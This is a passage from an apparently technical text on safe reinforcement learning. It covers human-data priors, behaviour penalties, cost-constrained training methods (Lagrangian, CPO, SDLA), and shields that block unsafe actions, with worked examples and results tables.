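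But the policy is still a neural network, and knowing its general tendency doesn't explain a particular action. Saying that a delivery van favours right turns doesn't explain why it turned right at one junction and went straight on at another. The prior doesn't show which features of the state led to the turn. The prior is also a weak predictor of individual actions. If an agent in *Fog of Love* matched its prior exactly, always guessing the favoured option would be right only 60% of the time.

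The experiments were also small, covering one grid, four bank customers and two simplified games. None tested whether people who know the prior understand or predict the agent better than people who don't. A user study of the kind Gyevnar and Towers recommend would test this.

The case that the method improves control is stronger. As with adjustable reward weights, we can predict the direction of λ's effect but not its size. If the policy is optimal at each setting, raising λ can't move it further from the prior.

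### Priors learned from people

Human behaviour is too complicated to write down as a short list of probabilities, but a network can learn a prior from recordings of it. This is useful when an agent has to coordinate with people, because agents that train only against copies of themselves may settle on conventions that no person shares.

One example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's help to win it. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) studies the version in which players cannot talk to one another. An earlier agent that learned without human data was superhuman at a two-player variant, but it played the full game poorly with anyone except itself. Starting from a network trained on human games did not solve the problem, because further training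 still moved the policy away from human conventions.

Their method instead keeps a penalty throughout. A network trained to imitate human moves serves as the prior, or anchor, and the agent plans each turn with essentially the formula derived above. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had already shown that this kind of planning, with a weight of 0.1, predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and scored much higher when playing against it. Bakhtin and colleagues added a range of weights, so that the agent assumes other players stay close to the anchor to varying degrees, while it uses a low weight for its own moves. It can therefore expect others to follow human conventions and still depart from them when doing so gives it an advantage.

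The resulting agent, Diplodocus, played 200 games with 62 people, each game pitting one anonymous agent against six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. The tournament measured playing strength, not whether people could follow the agents' reasoning.

Driving calls for similar coordination. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers against copies of themselves, with a penalty for departing from an anchor policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving. The 3% collision rate they highlight comes from the training scenes, with the policy controlling every car. In 10,000 new scenes, where the other cars replayed recorded human journeys, the policy collided in 14.7% of cases, compared with 27.3% without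 the penalty. It left the road slightly more often with the penalty (9.3% of cases) than without it (7.0%). The anchor reached its destination only 44% of the time in these tests, while the trained policy did so 76% of the time, so reinforcement learning had corrected many of the anchor's faults.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a faster simulator to train for 20 billion steps and varied the amount of human data. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table gives results with replayed human traffic. The last row is for SMART, a model trained mainly by imitation.

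| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The anchor also made collisions less severe. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles an hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Discounting encourages an agent to arrive as early as possible, and the policy without an anchor finished its journeys in an average of 38 steps. The anchored policy averaged 64, kept a greater distance from other cars and gave way at junctions, without a specific reward for any of these behaviours.

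Both driving studies put the anchor first in the KL divergence. This penalises the policy for giving low probability to actions that a human driver would probably take, but does not forbid actions that the anchor never takes. That is sensible when the anchor was trained on only half an hour of driving, which may not include an emergency stop, but it means the penalty can't enforce a ban on particular actions.

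Replayed cars don't react to the policy, so it can't learn how a real driver would respond to being cut off. On the 200 hardest scenes, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads, and they don't fully understand how the anchor's properties affect the final policy. Engineers can steer the policy by choosing which recordings to use, but the anchor is itself a neural network and is no easier to interpret than the policy.

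### Smooth, legible and focused policies

Some penalties have no prior policy at all and discourage a general quality of behaviour. The simplest target is jerky control. Networks often switch rapidly between opposing commands, which wastes power and wears out motors. In 2021 Siddharth Mysore and colleagues introduced a method called CAPS that adds two terms:

λ₁ ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ + λ₂ ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖

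CAPS penalises changes in the action from one step to the next. It also penalises different actions in a state s and a slightly altered copy, s̃, so that sensor noise has less effect. On a real quadrotor drone, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80%.

A smoothness penalty applies to necessary changes in action as well as pointless ones. If a steering command alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 for ten steps, its nine changes add up to 1.8, while an emergency stop that takes the brake from 0 to 1 is a single change of 1.0. A weight high enough to remove the oscillation may therefore also weaken the emergency stop. Grad-CAPS, a 2024 successor, penalises changes in the rate at which the action moves. A steady turn of the wheel then receives little penalty, but zigzagging and sudden braking are still penalised heavily.

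A robot's behaviour is legible if someone watching can quickly tell what it is trying to do, which smooth movement doesn't guarantee. In 2022, Michele Persiani and Thomas Hellström proposed penalising actions that would be just as likely if the robot had a different goal. Suppose a robot is heading for the left of two doors, and an observer initially thinks both equally likely. Driving straight ahead is equally likely for either door, so the observer learns nothing from it. If a robot going to the left door veers left with probability 0.6, and one going to the right door does so with probability 0.1, seeing the robot veer left raises the observer's confidence in the left door to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The robot may have to take a longer path to make its goal clear, and the calculation relies on an accurate model of the observer. Someone who doesn't know about the left door will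 misread the same movement.

Designers can also penalise the network's sensitivity to its inputs, usually measured by the gradient of the output with respect to each input, in the hope that it will rely on a few relevant inputs and give cleaner saliency maps. In Pong, however, penalising either the absolute values or the squares of these gradients does not favour a policy that relies on the ball alone. The ball and the opponent's paddle stay at almost the same height, so a policy can play equally well by responding to the ball alone, to the paddle alone, or half to each, with gradients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The absolute values add up to 1 in all three cases, so a penalty on their sum does not distinguish between them. The squares add up to 1, 1 and 0.5, so a squared penalty favours the policy that responds to both.

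For classifiers, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez solved this in 2017 by penalising gradients only on inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. If the paddle is marked as irrelevant, the squared penalties become 0, 1 and 0.25, and the policy that follows the ball has the lowest. In reinforcement learning, David Bertoin and colleagues (2022) avoid the need for labels by training action values to stay the same when only the most influential pixels are visible. Their agents handled unfamiliar backgrounds in simulated control tasks better than earlier agents did. But the method uses the agent itself to identify the influential pixels, so an agent that already follows the opponent's paddle could learn to follow it more closely.

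## Training under explicit limits on cost

Many requirements specify how often a behaviour may occur, such as "off the road at most 1% of the time". A penalty weight doesn't set this frequency, but designers can use the requirement directly in training if they keep the cost separate from the reward and set a limit on it.

The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds one or more cost functions to the usual states, actions and rewards, and gives each cost a limit dₖ. The goal is to

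maximise J(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

where J(π) is the expected return and Cₖ(π) is the expected total of cost k.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for most safety requirements, more safety has no practical use beyond some point. A penalty keeps lowering the cost past that point and worsens task performance, whereas a limit has no effect once the policy meets it.

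### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of two policies. Policy A is fast, earning 10 per trip but scraping the wall 0.4 times per trip on average. Policy B earns 6 and averages 0.05 scrapes. The limit is 0.1, so A breaks it and B meets it with room to spare. The robot can do better than B by choosing between them at random before each trip. If it picks A with probability p, the limit requires

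0.4p + 0.05(1 − p) ≤ 0.1

so p can be at most 1/7. The robot then earns 10/7 + 36/7, or about 6.57. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but a constrained one may not.

With a penalty of λ per scrape, A is worth 10 − 0.4λ and B is worth 6 − 0.05λ. These are equal when λ = 4/0.35, or about 11.4. A is the best policy below that value, and B is the best above it. At 11.4 the mix is no better than either policy alone, so no penalty would make the robot prefer it. This value is also the rate at which the return rises as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.11 would increase the return by 0.01 × 11.4, or about 0.11. If the designer doubled every reward, the matching penalty would double to about 22.9, but the limit and the mix would stay the same.

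The limit holds only on average. On one trip in seven the robot uses A, whose expected cost is four times the limit. The robot averages about one scrape against the wall every ten trips, but the limit doesn't prevent several scrapes on the same trip.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common training method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. It uses the function

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

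where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between two steps. In the policy step, PPO or another standard algorithm improves the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost. In the multiplier step, the algorithm measures the average cost and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

where η is a learning rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the cost is over the limit and can fall when the policy is cautious. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods dominate safe reinforcement learning among algorithms that don't learn a model of the environment.

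For the delivery robot, suppose η is 10, λ starts at 0 and the policy step always finds the best policy. The robot uses A, which exceeds the limit by 0.3, so λ rises by 3 per round until it reaches 12. The robot then switches to B, which is 0.05 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 per round to 11. At 11 the robot uses A for one round, which raises λ to 14, and then B for six rounds, which bring λ back to 11. This cycle repeats forever. Its average cost is exactly 0.1, but training ends with either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which is too cautious.

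A neural policy changes gradually instead of switching, but its cost still tends to swing above and below the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this using control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. By then the penalty is too strong and pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the cost rises above the limit again.

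Their remedy sets the multiplier from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current violation, I is the running total of violations, and ∂ is any increase in cost since the last update. The Δ term reacts immediately, and the ∂ term reacts to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the Δ term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high. Raising the learning rate of the ordinary method also removed it, but the multiplier then fluctuated so much that returns were lower. The benefit may depend on the task, since *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning.

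### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to come close to meeting the limit, not only the last one. Their method, CPO, solves a small problem at each update:

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to C(π_old) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_old) ≤ δ

A and A_C are the advantages for reward and cost, respectively. The first condition predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data. The second keeps the KL divergence between the policies small, because that prediction is reliable only for similar policies. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update. If no policy within the KL limit meets the cost limit, CPO takes a step that reduces the cost without regard to reward.

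Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact update the cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. If the cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. In practice, the updates are also approximate.

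In the experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit more consistently than a Lagrangian method did. The experiments also showed that fixed penalties can be sensitive to the choice of weight. One task rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower area. With a weight of 1, the robot ignored the boundary, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

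Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, later got the opposite result. They built Safety Gym, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The table shows averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO without a limit scores 1. "Excess cost" is the amount over the limit at the end of training, and "cost during training" covers the whole run. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO.

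| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* calls the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". These methods gave up most of the return, so that verdict depends on ranking any policy that meets the limit above any policy that breaks it. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, also found Lagrangian methods safest and CPO-type methods better at keeping reward. CPO is probably less safe because approximation errors push it over the limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that CPO then has to take extra steps to recover, which doesn't always work well.

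### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to improve the multiplier step. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the ordinary and three-term rules are special cases of this controller. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own multiplier. Using a network this way can make the oscillation worse, partly because it may generalise from a hazard to the safe area around it. The method therefore adds a term that reacts immediately to violations.

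*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents SDLA, which recalculates the multiplier λ from each new batch of episodes. It adds the batch's average cost to a second average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high return after the penalty. The penalty starts when this sum exceeds the limit. If every episode has the same cost and the limit is 25, the penalty starts at a cost of 12.5. With the standard settings, λ at a cost of 20 is 0.1 × (20 + 20 − 25) = 1.5. If the most rewarding episodes are also the most costly, the penalty starts at a lower average cost, which is sensible because training is about to make those episodes more common.

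On a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, SDLA exceeded the limit in 6.7% of training updates, compared with 38.7% for an ordinary Lagrangian method, and the final rewards were almost equal. A variant that also started penalising early, but at a fixed point, exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates, so an early start explains only part of the improvement. SDLA's multiplier changed more than ten times as much per update as the ordinary method's, so a steadier multiplier doesn't explain the improvement.

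SDLA was also the only method to stay within the limit in all 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark where agents see through a first-person camera. The three-term method exceeded the limit in nine settings, though never by more than 5%. SDLA scored higher than human players in six settings but lower in the other 12, sometimes by a wide margin. The human scores are averages over only ten episodes.

### Rare large losses

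A limit on average cost does not distinguish between a policy that has a cost of 10 in every episode and one that has no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth. To distinguish between them, designers can limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some amount. They can also limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst 1% of episodes, this average is 10 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second. *TRC* (2023) presents a method similar to CPO that limits the conditional value at risk.

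*Saute RL* reports how costs were spread between episodes while a simulated car learned to reach goals among hazards.

| Method | Average cost | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Three-term Lagrangian | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on conditional value at risk | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The three-term method had a lower average cost than training without a limit, but its worst episodes had higher costs. Sauté gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an extra input, so it can take fewer risks as the budget runs out. The bottom two methods in the table also had much lower average costs, so the table doesn't show how they would compare with the others at the same average cost.

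Limits on rare losses need far more data. Of 1,000 episodes, only ten provide information about the worst 1%, and a disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes will probably not occur.

### Specifying how game characters behave

Limits are also useful where safety isn't the concern. Computer-controlled characters in a video game have to follow many rules of behaviour, and a policy trained only to win may look absurd. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the games company Ubisoft, describes an agent in the fighting game *For Honor* that learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent by running away and then ambushing it, which wasn't what the designer wanted.

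*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021), from Ubisoft and the Quebec AI institute Mila, first measures how hard it is to find suitable penalties. The researchers trained a character to reach a goal in an arena. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, and to stay out of lava and keep enough energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker rule, many weights worked. With the marker and lava rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that followed both rules and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

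Their alternative has three parts. The first is to use only indicator costs, which are 1 when a behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of time the character spends on that behaviour, so a designer can set the limit as a percentage, such as 10% for jumping, without a trial run to find a suitable scale. To require a behaviour instead of restricting it, the designer swaps the 0 and the 1.

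The second part keeps the multipliers from growing without limit. Each rule k has an adjustable number zₖ, and its multiplier is

λₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(a₀) + Σ e^(zⱼ))

where a₀ is a constant and the sum covers all the rules. The main reward gets whatever remains, so the weights always add up to 1. To test this, the researchers gave a character the impossible rule of never touching the ground for 7.5 million steps, then replaced it with an achievable one. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the impossible rule kept growing until learning collapsed. With normalised ones, training stayed stable.

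Normalising can give an unmet rule nearly all the weight, which leaves the character little reason to learn its task. Suppose there are two rules and a₀ is 0. If z is 5 for one rule and 0 for the other, the first rule gets 98.7% of the weight and the main reward gets only 0.7%. With five rules imposed at once, the character followed all of them but never learned to reach the goal.

The third part, the bootstrap constraint, solves this by making success a rule too. The character must reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and the multiplier for this rule rises while it falls short. The algorithm weights the main reward by the larger of its own leftover weight and the success multiplier. The main reward also includes small bonuses for moving closer to the goal, so the character gets useful feedback before it first succeeds.

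With the bootstrap constraint, the character reached its goal and met all five limits: at most 10% of the time looking away from the marker, 40% off the ground, and 1% each in lava, above the speed limit and low on energy. Adding the success rule without linking it to the main reward also worked, but more slowly. The method also succeeded with four rules on a much larger map with buildings, mountains and jump pads, although training took up to 50 million steps. Brodeur's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars* describes a later Ubisoft project that applied the approach to vehicles on varied terrain.

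The comparison with hand-set penalties isn't quite even, because each penalty run lasted 3 million steps and each run with five limits lasted 10 million. Some of the failed weights might have worked with longer training. But the 343 penalty runs used about a billion steps in total, and a designer who changed one requirement would have to search for new weights. The experiments did not test whether players find the resulting characters more natural.

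### Rules written as scenarios

An indicator cost needs code that detects the behaviour, which is harder when a rule depends on earlier actions. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, write such rules as scenarios, small programs that wait for events and block others. They applied this to a wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. At each step it moves forward or turns 30 degrees left or right. One of their three rules forbids turning back and forth on the spot:

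```
after turn_left:     block turn_right
after turn_right:    block turn_left
after move_forward:  block nothing
```

The other two rules forbid turning more than 180 degrees in one direction and turning away when the path to the target is clear. During training, the robot can still choose a forbidden action, but each one adds 1 to the cost of the rule it breaks. An engineer can add a rule without changing the others. In an earlier version, *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the rules changed the reward instead, so each new rule could require the engineer to adjust the penalties again.

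An ordinary Lagrangian method reduced the violations but left the robot poor at reaching its target. Corsi and colleagues therefore gave the reward at least half of the total weight and kept the multipliers at zero until the robot succeeded in more than 60% of recent episodes. The success rate rose from about 87% without rules to 95% with them. Violations of the three rules fell from about 13, 3 and 17 per episode to almost none.

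The researchers then used a verification program to search for any input that would make a network break a rule. They checked 60 networks trained with the rules and 60 trained without them, all with success rates of at least 85%.

| Rule | Training | Proved to comply | Violation found | No answer in 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No turning back and forth | Without rules | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| | With rules | 38 | 22 | 0 |
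| No turns over 180° | Without rules | 0 | 51 | 9 |
| | With rules | 41 | 0 | 19 |
| No turning when clear | Without rules | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| | With rules | 34 | 9 | 17 |

The 22 networks that could still turn back and forth show that a low violation rate doesn't prove compliance. Some inputs that trigger a violation may never occur in practice, but the engineer can't assume that.

### When limits fail

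If no policy can meet a limit, the ordinary multiplier λ rises indefinitely. With a limit of 0.03, the delivery robot's policy B would still average 0.05 scrapes, so λ would rise by 0.2 per round. A designer who sees λ rising while the cost stays level can't tell whether the limit is impossible to meet or the policy hasn't learned to meet it.

Capping the multiplier keeps training stable, but it can lead a policy to break a limit it could have met. The delivery robot needs a multiplier of about 11.4, so with a cap of 10 it would use policy A on every trip and exceed the limit fourfold. Corsi and colleagues' weighting has a similar effect, because the costs together can never count for more than the reward. This worked for their robot because it earned only about 1 for reaching its target, so a single violation could matter as much as success. In a task with much larger rewards, the same weighting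 could be too weak.

A policy that meets its cost limit at the end of training may have exceeded it many times while learning. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over all of training. In their tests, the Lagrangian methods ended close to the limit but still had about a quarter as many unsafe interactions as PPO during training. Training in a simulator avoids the harm, but the policy has met the limit only in the simulator. None of these methods checks individual actions once the policy is in use, so a guarantee on every step requires a separate component.

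The cost can also fail to capture what people meant. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that people can teach a cost through examples or comparisons, as they can a reward. They also conjecture that costs should transfer better between tasks, since a robot should avoid hitting people whatever it is building. Better transfer doesn't help if the cost leaves something out. For example, an indicator cost for touching a patient too hard depends on the designer's threshold and counts every press above it the same. A robot could therefore stay within its limit by replacing several slightly rough touches with one that breaks a bone.

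## Blocking unsafe actions and proving safety

A shield checks each action the policy proposes against a safety model and blocks or replaces unsafe ones, whereas a cost limit acts only during training. A shield works even if nobody can understand how the policy chooses actions. Engineers can also try to prove that the network itself never chooses an unsafe action, which is harder.

### From a safety rule to a blocked action

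Building a shield requires a safety rule and a model of the parts of the environment that affect that rule. Suppose a delivery robot must never enter a stairwell. The model tracks only the robot's distance from the stairwell, in tiles, and its speed, from 0 to 3. It can leave out parcels, customers and camera images. At each step, the robot speeds up by one, keeps its speed or slows down by one, then moves forward the number of tiles given by its new speed.

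A program then works backwards from the accident. It lists the states in which the robot is in the stairwell, adds every state from which all available actions lead to a listed state, and repeats this until the list stops growing. For instance, a robot three tiles away at speed 3 cannot stop in time, because braking takes it to one tile away at speed 2, and braking again takes it into the stairwell. The finished list shows that the robot can stay safe at speed 1 from any tile, at speed 2 from at least two tiles away, and at speed 3 from at least four.

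While the policy runs, the shield predicts the result of each proposed action and looks it up. If the robot is four tiles away at speed 2, keeping that speed leaves it two tiles away, which is safe. Speeding up would leave it one tile away at speed 3, so the shield blocks that action.

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced this kind of shield to reinforcement learning in 2018. If the model is right and the robot starts in a safe state, the shield guarantees that the robot never breaks the rule. The shield also never interferes with a policy that would obey the rule without it.

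### Masking and replacement

A shield can remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, which is called masking, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Suppose the policy assigns a probability of 0.5 to speeding up, 0.3 to keeping speed and 0.2 to braking. If speeding up is unsafe, masking changes these probabilities to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. With masking, the policy learns only from actions that it chose and the robot carried out, but the training algorithm has to accept a mask.

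Replacing unsafe actions works with any algorithm. The substitute can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the permitted action with the highest Q-value. However, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) warn in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that replacement can bias learning. If the robot brakes whenever the policy tries to speed up near the stairs, but the algorithm records the action as speeding up, it credits the safe result to the wrong action. The policy may then keep trying to speed up and come to depend on the shield. Recording the braking instead solves this for Q-learning, but standard policy-gradient methods assume that the recorded actions were sampled from the policy.

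### Allowing a limited risk

If a robot can slip, every action may carry some risk, and a shield that allows none would block everything. Probabilistic shields instead calculate the risk of each action:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the lowest accident probability that any policy could achieve from s′, and it equals 1 if the accident has already happened. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it usually allows only the least risky ones.

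Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of falling down the stairs when it crosses an icy tile, but could then avoid all further risk. Crossing has a risk of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, so a shield with a 5% threshold allows it. But this figure is correct only if the robot takes no further risks, and the shield doesn't enforce this. At the next icy tile, it allows another 5% risk. After 20 such tiles, the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

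Many shields also look only a fixed number of steps ahead. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving an agent a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a 5% threshold and a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

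### Guaranteeing the total risk

A shield could instead keep a running total of the risk taken. Suppose the overall limit is 10%. Crossing the first icy tile adds 5%. The second adds 0.95 × 5% = 4.75%, because the robot reaches it only 95% of the time. A third would bring the total to 14.3%, so the shield blocks it.

This fails when chance can lead the robot to different places. Suppose a coin toss sends it to one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the overall limit on the chance of an accident is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one of the rooms meets the limit. A policy that takes it in both always ends in an accident, yet the running total in either room is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit.

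Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, use an example like this to prove that no shield can always guarantee such a limit without ever interfering with a safe policy. A shield in the left room has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. Assuming the best case for the other room leads it to allow the fatal exit in both rooms, and assuming the worst case leads it to block the exit in both.

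Their solution is to decide in advance which risks to allow. The method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the policy's choices. It adds each choice to the permitted list only if the most dangerous policy the list would then allow still meets the overall limit. In the two-room example, it would permit the fatal exit in whichever room came up first in the log. The method can also build the list while the policy is in use, as long as it updates the shield only between episodes.

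The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety. The per-step shield limits how much risk each choice can add.

| Shield | Crashes, 5% limit | Choices allowed | Crashes, 20% limit | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all | 24.0% | all |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Per-step limit | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | nearly all |
| Built from a log | 5.0% | 25.9% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
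| Built during use | 4.9% | 25.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The per-step shield was hardly more permissive than the strictest shield at the lower limit and had no effect at the higher limit. The new shields met both limits, but they require a fully known model, and the largest model tested had about 87,000 states.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) have the policy carry a risk budget from step to step. With each action, the policy assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these, weighted by probability, can't exceed the current budget. An accident counts as 1 in that average. With a budget of 0.05, crossing an icy tile with a 2% risk of an accident leaves (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.031, for the rest of the episode, while crossing one with a 5% risk leaves nothing.

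In the two-room example, the policy has to divide its budget before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, so the shield can allow either safe policy and still rule out the dangerous one. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' proof, because the split now gives the shield information about how the policy would act in the room it doesn't reach.

### Building the model from code

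Someone still has to write the model, usually in a specialised language that few reinforcement learning developers know. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, TempestPy, calculates shields in Python and connects them to standard training software. A companion library, MiniGridSafe, generates this model from the code that defines a grid world, including slippery tiles and moving opponents. The developer specifies the unsafe event and a threshold, and the tool calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training.

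In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but fell in throughout training. In another test, the model assumed that an opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach its goal and avoid the opponent, while the unshielded one did neither reliably.

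Automatic generation works here because the same code defines both the world and the model. For other environments, developers must write the model themselves, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The tool also lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Developers can estimate the probabilities in a model from data, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may be unsafe. Suppose a robot falls in 3 of 100 crossings. The estimated risk is 3%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield uses the worst probabilities within such intervals, so it would block this crossing if the risk limit were 5%. After 300 falls in 10,000 crossings, the interval would be about 2.7% to 3.4%, and the shield could allow the crossing.

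The researchers sampled every action in every state of their simulated test environments up to 20,000 times. Shields based on intervals met their safety limits, while those based on simple estimates often failed when data were limited. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The safety guarantee holds with 95% confidence, provided developers know which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any transition can have. The experiments are only a rough check on this guarantee, because each safety measurement covered just 15 episodes.

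Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the agent learns and update the shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield can stay too strict, because it blocks actions the agent hasn't tried often enough and so prevents the agent from gathering the data to show that they are safe. Their agent therefore ignores the shield in the 5% of steps when it explores at random. This helps it find better routes but leaves those steps unprotected during training.

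Uncertainty also makes the agent less effective. In a task about visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, an unshielded agent earned 30.4 points on average but was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.9 points. With a shield that used learned probabilities, it was unsafe in 4.0% of episodes but earned only 8.3 points. Doubling the second shield's lookahead to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes to 1.5% and the score to 1.2 points.

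### Keeping a way back to safety

Robots with continuous positions and speeds have too many states to list. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead requires a simple backup controller and a region where that controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The shield allows an action only if it predicts that the backup controller could then return the system to that region without an accident. It makes this prediction with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns the dynamics from experience and gives a margin of error for each prediction.

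The allowed risk at each step is small enough that the total risk stays within a chosen limit. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the allowed risk was 0.01% per step, which adds up to at most 10% over 1,000 steps. The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are smooth, the margins of error are accurate and the predictions roughly follow a bell curve.

In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agents had no accidents in the tests at the end of training. They had some earlier, before the statistical model became accurate. On Hopper, the shield overrode the policy at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright and nothing for hopping forward, so this result shows only that the backup controller can keep the robot standing still.

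*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for a ready-made backup controller by training one to minimise the probability of an accident. If developers know the transition probabilities, the agent is guaranteed to be safe from the start of training. If the method estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. Without any model, the method guarantees only that its estimates of safety will eventually become correct.

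### Barrier functions and safe actions

Engineers often protect continuous controllers with a barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The condition on each action is

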